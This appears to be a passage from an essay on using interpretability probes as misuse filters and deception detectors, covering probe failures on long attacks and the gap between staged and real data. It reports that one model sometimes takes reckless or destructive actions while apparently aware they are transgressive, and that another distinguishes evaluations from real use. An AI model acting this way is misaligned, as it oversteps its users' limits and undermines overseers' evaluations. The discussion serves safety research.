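By July 2026, such analyses were regularly used to judge the other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers work on the model's internals in its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

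### How much a detector has to explain

The Gemini probes have a small network and several attention heads, so they may compute the answer themselves, as linguists had warned that powerful probes can. This doesn't matter for a misuse filter, because security experts can label the prompts without looking inside the model. The filter works if it misses few attacks and raises few false alarms on the traffic it actually receives.

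The condition about actual traffic is hard to meet. The linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones. Kramár and colleagues found this failure because they knew Gemini would receive long prompts and could build a test for them. To fix it, they had to understand why averaging fails, but they did not need to explain how Gemini represents attacks.

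Researchers also can't draw conclusions about the model itself from a filter's accuracy. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. A probe that reliably activated during such actions would be enough to stop them. To support the claim about awareness, researchers would also have to show that the signal represents a violated rule and not just the kind of text in which people discuss violations, and security experts can't supply correct labels for that distinction.

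Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Developers who calibrate a deception probe on staged scenarios may therefore be using activations that differ systematically from those in real use. They can avoid this problem with misuse filters by checking them against real conversations, but confirmed examples of deception in real use are much harder to find.
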